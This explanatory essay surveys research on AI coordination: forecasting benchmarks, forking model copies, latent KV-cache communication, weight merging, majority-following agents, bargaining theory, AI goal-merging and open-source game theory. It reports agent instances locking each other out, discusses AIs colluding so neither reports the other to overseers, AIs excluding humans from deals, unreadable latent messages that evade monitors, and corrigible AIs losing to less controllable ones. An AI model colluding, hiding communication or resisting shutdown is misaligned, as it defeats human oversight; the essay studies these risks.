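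Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The AI systems may also be copying current betting prices, which ForecastBench shows forecasters for some questions. GPT-4.5's answers matched those prices almost perfectly. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten the prices. A price already sums up what many traders have read, so repeating it doesn't show that a system can read and judge information on its own.

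Wang and colleagues addressed the copying problem by blocking known prediction-market sites. On 54 of their questions, they could compare the models with prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The leading models did about as well as the market when they could search for information, but every model did worse than the market without search.

On their full set of questions, GPT-6 Astra's squared error without search was 17% lower than that of someone who answers "50%" every time. With search, it was 31% lower. The models that read the most pages generally gained the most. But the gains diminished as more sources were added. An archive of news and Wikipedia articles provided about four fifths of the improvement, and adding live web search to it made no statistically clear difference for any model.

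On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% guess, both with and without search. Some of these failures were probably unavoidable, since a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will still look wrong three times in ten. Nobody knows how many of the others a better forecaster could have avoided. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that social events are predictable only up to some unknown limit. If the best humans are already close to that limit, AI forecasters will not be much more accurate than they are. AI forecasters could still produce forecasts for thousands of decisions that no organisation would pay a team of experts to study.

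## Do copies of one model coordinate better than people?

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists four advantages that digital minds might have in working together: copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Sotala was writing about hypothetical minds, including "uploads" (human minds running as software). Today's language models have some version of all four advantages, so researchers can now check how well each one works.

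### Copying a model and what it has read

An operator with a trained model and enough chips can start another instance almost at once, with all the original's skills. Adding a person takes far longer. According to figures Sotala quotes, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child then still had to learn a job. Dwarkesh Patel's picture of fully automated firms relies heavily on the ability to copy trained models.

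The operator can also copy what an instance has read. Suppose an instance has read a company's contracts. The operator can save the intermediate results the model computed for that text and start ten new instances from them, one to check the dates, another to check the payment terms and so on. Programmers call this *forking*. Each fork starts as if it had read the contracts itself. A human manager would have to brief ten people, who would understand the briefing differently, or wait for all ten to read the contracts.

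Once the forks begin work, though, none of them sees what the others find. The usual remedy is shared memory, such as a folder or forum that every agent can read and write to. This has the same weakness as shared files in a human office, because one agent has to realise that a fact is worth posting and another has to look for it.

When only one copy of a model has learned something, the developer can easily pass on the skill by replacing all the other copies with that one. A hospital can't do this with its best surgeon. But replacing the other copies also discards anything they had learned separately. If a thousand copies have each learned something different, the developer has to combine what they learned.

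It is easy to copy an instance of a model but much harder to combine the copies' findings. Researchers have tried to make combining them easier by letting running models exchange internal states and by merging models' weights after training.

### Communicating without words

Sotala argued that people misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words. Copies of one model should misunderstand each other less, since they all learned the same concepts, and they might also be able to communicate without words.

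The intermediate results that make forking possible are stored in the *KV cache*. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers there: a *key*, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a *value*, which holds the information later tokens can take from it. A second copy that receives the cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

Text is a narrow channel by comparison. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has to compress a rich internal state into words, one token at a time, and the receiver then has to reconstruct what the sender meant. This is slow, and some of the meaning may be lost for good.

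*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which models work together with little text. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy reasons by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input, instead of choosing a word, and then passes its whole cache to the next copy. Only the solver writes any text. Over nine sets of test questions, the system was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and teams that exchanged text. It ran about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens.

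Zou and colleagues call the exchange "lossless". They prove that a copy which receives the cache will produce the same output as one that receives the sender's reasoning as input. We can't tell from this whether the receiver does better because of what the sender worked out.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by swapping the caches. They gave the sender a short list of made-up facts, such as which code word went with each of four invented names, and asked the receiver about one of them. The receiver could only guess unless the facts reached it. They ran the test on LatentMAS, KVComm, and Fu and colleagues' C2C. KVComm passes on the cache from only some of the model's layers, and C2C translates one model's cache into a form a different model can use.

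| What the receiver was given | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts in words | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| The sender's cache | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| The cache from a different question | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |

Guessing would score 25% on this test. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly. When the receiver was given the wrong cache, it did worse than guessing because it answered from the wrong list. With another model, Mistral-Nemo, the receiver got only about 85% right from the cache, compared with almost 100% from words. KVComm passed on a little, and C2C passed on nothing that the researchers could detect.

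Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary test questions, which the receiver could read for itself. Replacing the sender's cache with one from a different question made almost no difference. Qwen3 answered 93.7% of school maths problems correctly with either cache. On medical exam questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping in the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from having some normal cache, and very little from the sender's processing of the question.

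*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found more real communication on harder maths problems. A small Qwen3 model gained 15 points from the sender's message. It still gained 8.3 points when the message came from a different problem, so the other 6.7 depended on what the sender had worked out about the problem being solved.

These results suggest that internal states should help most when the sender has read something that the receiver hasn't. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*. Three copies each read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens apiece, and a fourth had to answer a question that drew on all of them.

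When the readers sent their entire caches, the three caches filled so much of the receiver's context window that it had no room to answer any of the questions. The caches were also large. A cache for Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model takes up 144 kilobytes per token, so 40,000 tokens come to almost six gigabytes, while the text itself would fit in a fraction of a megabyte. Rossi and colleagues instead had the receiver send its question to the readers, and each reader sent back only the most relevant parts of its cache. With a quarter of the cache, accuracy rose from 41% with text messages to 55%, and the typical time to finish fell from 612 seconds to 192. Across four families of models, the gain over text was between 7 and 21 points.

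This is good evidence that copies can communicate better than they do in words. But it comes from only 50 questions, and the copies did well because they left most of the material out. Even if everything were transferred perfectly, the receiving copy would still have the problem of finding what matters in a very long context.

It is less clear whether different models can communicate in this way. Fu and colleagues report that C2C beat text messages by 3% to 5% and was two and a half times as fast, which seems to conflict with the table above. One possible explanation is that both models read the same question in their tests. The translated cache may have helped the receiver interpret that question without carrying any new facts.

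All these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Leading models may be better at using each other's internal states, but developers also have reason to be cautious because people can't read a cache. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes a monitor that flagged 93% of such messages when someone had changed a fact inside them, but also 5% of unaltered ones. That test used made-up facts of a known kind, whereas a real-world overseer wouldn't know what to look for.

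### Merging what separate copies have learned

Hinton's agents frequently average their weight changes during training, so their weights never become very different. Copies that have trained separately for a long time are harder to combine.

The simplest method, *task arithmetic*, starts by subtracting the original weights from those of each trained copy. The difference represents what that copy has learned. Adding all the differences to the original gives the merged model:

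merged weights = original weights + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + …)

Here λ is a number that sets how strongly to apply the changes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training in maths raises it to 0.56 while training in law lowers it to 0.47. With λ equal to 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53, which suits neither skill. Merging does little harm if the two kinds of training mostly change different weights. If they often change the same weights in opposite directions, the merged model may be bad at both skills.

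Merging works well under good conditions. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model in nine fields, such as algebra, chemistry and programming, and merged them into 10,866 models. The merged models performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the fields, and merging took almost no computing time.

But the returns diminished quickly. The average error fell towards a fixed floor, and the part above the floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of copies merged. At that rate, merging five copies would remove 80% of a single copy's error above the floor, nine would remove 89%, twenty would remove 95%, and a thousand would remove 99.9%.

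These copies had all trained in the same way on clearly separate subjects, but copies at work in the world would have overlapping and sometimes conflicting experience. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested something closer to this, using four open models and, for each, twelve versions that other people had trained for their own purposes and published. Task arithmetic was the only one of six merging methods that reliably gave a better model than the original. The improvement was generally less than 1% averaged over 16 tests, which is far from every copy knowing whatever any copy has learned.

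Models that don't descend from the same original are harder still to merge. Two networks may both contain a unit that responds to city names, but it could be unit 12 in one and unit 407 in the other. Averaging the networks position by position mixes unrelated units, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this typically ruins the result even when both networks were good.

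It may be possible to line up the units before merging the networks. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) found a way to reorder one network's units so that the two networks interfere less when merged. They merged a network that recognises handwritten digits with one that recognises items of clothing, both tiny compared with a language model. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found that five separately trained language models organise the same texts in related ways, which gives some hope for merging larger networks. But this shows only that translation between the models might be possible, and nobody has yet merged such models into one that keeps all their skills.

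Sotala warned that most of the advantages he listed depend on how easily engineers can understand and modify minds. Skill transfer supports this, since engineers can copy a whole model perfectly but can't yet reliably add one model's knowledge of maritime law to another without disturbing anything else.

### Do shared weights mean shared aims?

Sotala's case for perfect cooperation starts from the economist Mancur Olson's work on why large groups fail to pursue their common interests. If a thousand small companies would all benefit from a new law, each is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying, because its own contribution would make little difference and it would benefit anyway. Sotala argues that engineers could build minds with no self-interest. Copies of such a mind would have nothing to gain by leaving the work to others, and the group would save what people spend on contracts,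 supervision and courts.

One objection is that copies diverge once their contexts and tasks differ, as when one bargains for a buyer and another for the seller. Sotala partly accepts this, allowing that uploads might cooperate no better than people do. A copy of a selfish person would also be selfish, so the two would compete if they wanted the same house.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three instances of one model had conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down each other's work and lock each other out.

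Each instance was trying to do what its user had asked. None was protecting its pay or hoping that someone else would do the work, the kind of selfishness Olson described. So a lack of self-interest isn't enough for perfect cooperation. The copies also need compatible instructions and need to know what the others are trying to do.

Defenders of Sotala's view can reply that the same experiment shows how quickly copies can make peace. With Anthropic's Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three instances accepted, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never ended. A truce may be easier between copies because each can predict what the others will probably accept from what it would accept itself. However, Anthropic didn't report how Mythos 5 would behave with two agents from other companies, so the truces might have happened because Mythos 5 is more reasonable than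 the older models, rather than because the instances were copies.

Whoever runs the copies can often avoid conflict between them by giving them all the same goal and telling each one about the others. Human employees given a common goal will still want promotions and time with their families. Copies therefore have an advantage over a human organisation when they have a single operator with consistent goals. They lose it when they work for rival users, who would need some way to make deals or merge their goals.

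### A thousand agents, one choice

If copies have compatible aims, does being alike help them settle on a plan? De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied a very simple version of this question in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They tested whether a large group of agents would settle on one of two meaningless options when nobody told them to agree.

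Half the agents started with option "k" and half with option "z". A program picked an agent at random, showed it all the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose one of the two options. The program repeated this until all the agents agreed or each had taken about ten turns. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing. Models often prefer one label to another (they strongly prefer "yes" to "no"), so the program kept swapping the labels at random to cancel this out.

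The ten models tested were from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an early version of the paper, reports that in groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

All but one of the models followed the same formula. Let m be the lead of one option over the other as a share of the group, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The chance that an agent picks the leading option is

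P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With a 60–40 split, an agent with β = 0.5 picks the leading option 55% of the time, hardly more than a coin toss. An agent with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time, which makes the lead grow, which in turn makes the next agent more likely to follow.

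The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours, so the researchers could use results from physics. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force. But for most models the force weakens as the group grows, so each model has a critical size beyond which full agreement is extremely unlikely.

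That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones can probably agree in even larger groups. The evidence is most limited for very large groups, because the timing results for GPT-4 Turbo include only one full run with 1,000 agents.

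Researchers disagree about why the limit exists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the cause is perception. In its analysis, agents followed a clear majority perfectly in groups of any size, but became worse at spotting a narrow majority as the list of names got longer. De Marzo and colleagues had found no such decline when they asked models only to count, and concluded that the social setting mattered. If perception is the problem, giving each agent the totals instead of a list of names should raise the limit considerably.

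The comparison with people is weaker than the title suggests. It relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with roughly 150 to 200 others, or up to 300 on some accounts. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people in such groups coordinate through relationships, language and shared goals, while these agents only saw a list of choices. Nobody gave the same list to a thousand people, who might well agree too if they also tended to pick the more popular letter. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

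### When everyone has the same idea

Agreeing on one option is useful when everybody has to do the same thing, like driving on the same side of the road. But many coordination problems require people to do different things. If thirty people turn up to clean a house and all choose to start with the kitchen, they get in each other's way and leave the other rooms untouched.

Anthropic has repeatedly seen agents make the same choices as one another. In an early version of an experiment in which agents had to build a computer game together, 30 agents came online at the same moment. Each needed to name its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than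 half the agents set out to build one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

Duplicate story titles are harmless, but the consequences were worse when agents had to share a computer system with room for only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents all wrote programs that asked for a place in the queue, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Asking more often is sensible for a single agent and fails only because all the others have the same idea.

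People often fail in this way too, for example when many try to buy concert tickets online at once. But some give up and others try again later, which spreads out the load. Anthropic expects copies in the same situation to act much more alike than people would, though it reports no human results for the same tasks. It also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

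Some of these problems have simple remedies. Computers on a shared network have long avoided repeated collisions by waiting a random time before retrying, and agents could do the same. An operator can also number the agents and give each one its own task, or provide a forum where they can agree on rules. These remedies all make the copies behave differently, so someone has to foresee that behaving alike will be a problem.

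Being alike doesn't guarantee that copies will help each other, either. Anthropic had agents that could talk to each other play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which wrecked their scores. Since they acted alike, they would have done better to cooperate.

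### Why agreement can be poor evidence

De Marzo's agents couldn't be wrong, because their choice between two letters had no right answer. When a question does have a right answer, a group's agreement is evidence for its answer only if its members could have made different mistakes.

Suppose eleven doctors each have a 70% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 92% of the time. With 101 doctors, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if all the doctors learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70% of the time, however many there are. They'll also be unanimous every time, so a patient who takes unanimity as a sign of certainty will be far too confident in the diagnosis.

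Most real groups are somewhere in between. For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n members' estimates is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. Adding another million copies would barely change either number, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

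Following the majority makes this worse. An agent that changes its answer to match the others no longer contributes what it knew, and the group's answer may depend on whichever view happened to lead early. Zhang and Emu cite a study in which talking to each other led agents to agree without better reasons, so the share of votes made the answer look more certain than it was.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up to the work on majority-following, found that conformity could leave groups of agents stuck in a position opposite to the one their members would choose on their own. An attacker could tip a group into such a position by planting a small number of agents, and the group stayed there after the attacker stopped.

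Human groups have correlated errors too, for example because economists read the same journals or committee members defer to the chair. No study described here measures whether errors are more correlated among copies of a model than in a typical committee, but there is good reason to expect that they are. Two economists have had different teachers and careers, whereas two copies have had exactly the same training. If that training left them with a false belief about a drug's side effects, asking a second copy won't reveal it.

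Giving each copy different documents to read would make some of their errors more independent, but not the errors that come from training. To make those more independent, the operator would need models from different developers, and even these may have learned from much of the same text. A mixed team would also lose some of the advantages of copies. Its members couldn't start from one another's saved reading or merge their weights by any established method, and they would probably have to explain things to each other in words.

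## Could AIs with different goals make agreements that people cannot?

Copies of a model that work for rival users can't rely on a shared goal, and neither can AIs from different developers, so they have to make deals. People often fail to make deals that would leave everyone better off. Whether AIs could do better depends on what stops people.

### Why two sides fight when both would gain from a deal

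The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked a similar question about governments in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so two governments should both prefer to settle on roughly the war's likely result rather than fight.

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 10. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.7, and each side loses 2 whoever wins. On average, A gets 7 − 2 = 5 from fighting and B gets 3 − 2 = 1. Any peaceful split that gives A between 5 and 9 leaves B with between 1 and 5, so both do better than by fighting. The range is 4 wide because the two sides together avoid losing 4.

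One reason rational sides may miss this range is that each knows things the other doesn't and may gain by lying about them. Suppose A's 70% chance of winning depends on a secret weapon that B doesn't know about, and B therefore puts A's chance at only 20%. B expects 8 − 2 = 6 from fighting, while A still expects 5. Together they want at least 11 from a prize of 10, so no split satisfies both.

If A told B about the weapon, B would have little reason to believe it, because A might make the same claim without having one. A demonstration might show B how to defend itself. Fearon sees this problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed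 Japan if it had told them.

A war can also start when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that fighting would cost B 2, and a 20% chance that it would cost B only 0.5. B will accept a demand of just under 7.5 in either case. If A demands just under 9, B will give in if its costs are high and fight if they are low. A expects to get 5 from a war, so the larger demand is worth about 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 to A. That is more than 7.5, so A does best to make the larger demand and run a one-in-five risk of war. B can't remove the risk by saying that it is willing to fight, because it would say so whatever its costs. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

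Fearon's other main reason is that the sides may be unable to make binding promises. Suppose A offers B 3 of the 10, but A's share includes a hill that would raise its chance of winning a later war to 90%. Once A holds the hill, B would expect −1 from fighting (a 10% chance of winning the 10, minus the 2 lost by fighting), so A could take B's 3 without resistance. B can foresee this, so it fights now, when it can still expect 1. Both sides would prefer the original deal if A could bind itself to keep it. Drawing lots for the prize doesn't help, because A could still attack if it lost the draw.

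Within a country, courts solve much of this problem by enforcing contracts, but no court can force governments to keep their promises to each other. AIs might do better than governments if they could prove what they know without revealing it, or bind themselves to an agreement without a court.

### Showing a secret without giving it away

An inventor may be unable to sell an idea because buyers won't pay for it before seeing it, and no longer need to pay once they have. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models this problem and finds that the inventor reveals nothing, so no sale takes place.

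The proposed solution is to have AI agents negotiate inside a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that keeps outsiders from reading its data. The buyer's agent can inspect the whole invention there. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes how the hardware then releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and releases neither if they don't. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that people can't prove they have forgotten something. An agent could keep a hidden copy too, but secure hardware can prevent this and let outsiders check that the hardware is running the agreed program.

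AIs could agree to compare secrets and reveal only the conclusion, which is very difficult for people. In principle, Russia and Japan could have sent AI agents to compare their war plans and report only who would probably win. But both governments would have had to trust the hardware, and the report would have given something away, since a surprising result suggests a hidden weapon. The agents would also have known only what their governments showed them, and hardware that keeps a list of guns secret can't check that the guns exist. The method is better suited to secrets that consist entirely of data, such as a chemical formula or a piece of software.

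### Merging into one AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a way around the problem of broken promises. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) points out that companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that work but makes it harder to get managers and staff to act in the company's interest.

AIs might be able to merge without this drawback. Two AIs could build a third that pursues a weighted combination of their goals, and then give it everything they own and know. They would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goals. Dai expects this to be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running. Once the original AIs have handed over their resources, neither can break the deal.

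This kind of merging combines goals, whereas the merging of weights described earlier combines skills. The new AI would try to maximise

w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two AIs negotiate. Suppose they set w at 0.7 to reflect A's greater strength and let the new AI divide the prize of 10. If every unit is worth the same to each side, a unit for A adds 0.7 to the total and a unit for B adds only 0.3. The new AI will therefore give all 10 to A, and B would have done better to fight. If each side instead values its share by the logarithm, so that extra units matter less and less, the new AI will divide the prize 7 to 3. The two AIs would have to understand their own goals very well to know what they were agreeing to.

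They would also have to agree on the weight w, and each could bluff about its strength to get a better one. So merging could solve the problem of broken promises but not that of hidden information. When a critic raised the difficulty of bargaining, Dai replied that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. In a large company, for example, everyone might gain if people stopped shirking and fighting over status, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

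Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge until only one was left. AIs that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to share a goal and have a trusted third party check that they had done so. But that process could stall when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party.

Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* draws two conclusions, one of them about law. Dai argues that AIs that can merge have no need for laws to keep the peace among themselves. He is replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people in a world of far more capable robots would be like retirees choosing a country to live in, with few skills to offer but able to live well as long as the robots respected property rights. Hanson thought the robots would have reason to respect those rights if they used the same laws among themselves. If Dai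 is right, preserving today's legal institutions would do little to protect people.

A *corrigible* AI, one that lets people shut it down or change how it works, could lose out to less controllable rivals if merging with other AIs brings large gains. Another AI may refuse to merge with it, since people could then shut down or change the merged AI too. A safety method that aims to keep an AI competitive would therefore have to preserve its ability to make deals with other AIs.

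### Programs that read each other

AIs might not need to merge if each could check what the other was going to do. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with A's payoff listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
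| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once and can't make binding promises, two self-interested players will both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose that both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. They get 2 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program will defect, so the player who switched will get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*.

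Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. Its weakness is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change the program's behaviour, is enough to make the other copy defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if two programs try to run each other, neither ever finishes.

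Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate:

1. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first will cooperate, and vice versa.
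2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so it can itself be proved.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a suitable formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. The system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds the proof, and they do.

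Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. It also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its system of logic proves only true statements. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and correct it in another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Programs like PrudentBot could cooperate with each other while taking advantage of anyone who trusted them unconditionally.

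A real program can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give computer-checked proofs about programs that look only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of one such program still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues also found that when programs have only partial information about their opponents, more information makes more cooperation possible. They see this partly as a danger, because if a developer relies on two AIs to report each other's misbehaviour, cooperation between the AIs means that neither reports the other.

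It is much harder to prove anything useful about an arbitrary program written by an opponent. In a 2013 tournament, entrants' programs could read each other's code before playing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

### Would AIs be able to read each other's goals?

Today's AI systems are even harder to check. In a 2023 online debate about whether AIs would coordinate well, a sceptic named Paulson objected that trained networks have no explicit *utility function*, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. Dai's weighted sum needs two such formulas. Exchanging code wouldn't solve the problem, because a network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and Paulson compared reading those to reading a brain scan.

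Dai had already answered a similar objection by arguing that AIs wouldn't need to write their goals as formulas if they could isolate the parts of their networks that represent those goals. They could then build a new AI to pursue a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs' goals were too entangled to isolate, AIs designed with separable goals could merge and outcompete them. This assumes that AIs designed this way would be almost as capable. Dai also argues more generally, without relying on utility functions, that engineers can try far more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds should coordinate much better than people, and that competition gives engineers a reason to look for them.

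The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AIs with different designs, goals and owners to find some way of leaving humans out of their deals, even if they also compete fiercely. He points to hunter-gatherers, who must have been surprised to find thousands of farmers supporting a professional army against them, and to the European powers that later divided up much of the world even though they were constantly fighting each other.

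These examples are good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a weaker group without trusting each other much. They are weaker evidence that AIs will be able to make perfect agreements, because the European powers relied on treaties and the balance of power and still went to war with each other in 1914.

AIs also have some disadvantages in making deals. A court can find and punish a person who breaks a contract because he has a body and usually an address, but a program might escape punishment by copying itself to another computer. Operators can also start and stop agents whenever they like, so an agent may not last long enough to earn a reputation worth protecting.

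Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people. But he thinks they will improve gradually, and that people will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans. Until then, in his view, AIs with different goals would still do better by trading and obeying laws than by fighting. Critics reply that gradual improvement could still end with many AIs acting as one. Barnett answers that people would see power concentrating and could act to stop it before the harm became extreme.

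Barnett's argument works best for deals that leave public traces, such as a merger between two companies, and less well for the kind of secret cooperation that worries Duclaux and colleagues. The competition Dai describes also makes it harder for a company to stop its AIs from making profitable deals, because it could lose business to a company that didn't.

### What happens when language models can bind themselves

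Paulson's objection matters less if AIs don't have to read each other's weights. A model can instead write a short program, let it make the decisions, and show the code to the other side.

Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Current models would probably do better, but the test was easier than real bargaining in one way, because nobody had written the programs to fool an AI reader.

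Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, write programs to play against each other. The agents wrote a new program for each of ten rounds, and from the second round on they could first read their opponents' previous code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents increasingly settled on simple programs that responded to the other player's past moves and read the opponent's code less. So repeated play probably accounted for much of the cooperation.

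The researchers also simulated a population in which agents with higher scores became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either honest cooperators or deceivers could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that only maximised their own score drove out both. This fits the theory, which shows that visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

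In Glass's experiment, players wrote their strategies as short documents in plain English instead of code. One player read the other's strategy, then either shared a sum of money equally or kept it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out what each strategy implied. The winner among nine strategies shared only with players that would share with it. Unconditional sharing came eighth and unconditional selfishness came last. The payoffs favoured cooperation, since receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost. More importantly, nobody could publish one strategy and follow another, because Claude applied the published text.

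Players can bind themselves with a contract without revealing how they make decisions. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

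*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, propose such contracts and vote on them. It compared contracts with other arrangements in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. With a mediator, players could let a program with publicly known rules decide for them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

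| Arrangement | Average result | After higher-scoring models became more common |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their partners' histories also visible | 23% | Not tested |
| New partners, with only their own past games visible | 32% | Not tested |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These results support Fearon's view that rational players often fail to cooperate because they can't commit to doing so. Recent models almost always defected when they played once with no arrangement, but mostly cooperated when they could sign a contract. The researchers had told them to maximise their own points, so they were not cooperating out of kindness. The results show less about how hidden strength affects cooperation, because the models knew the payoffs.

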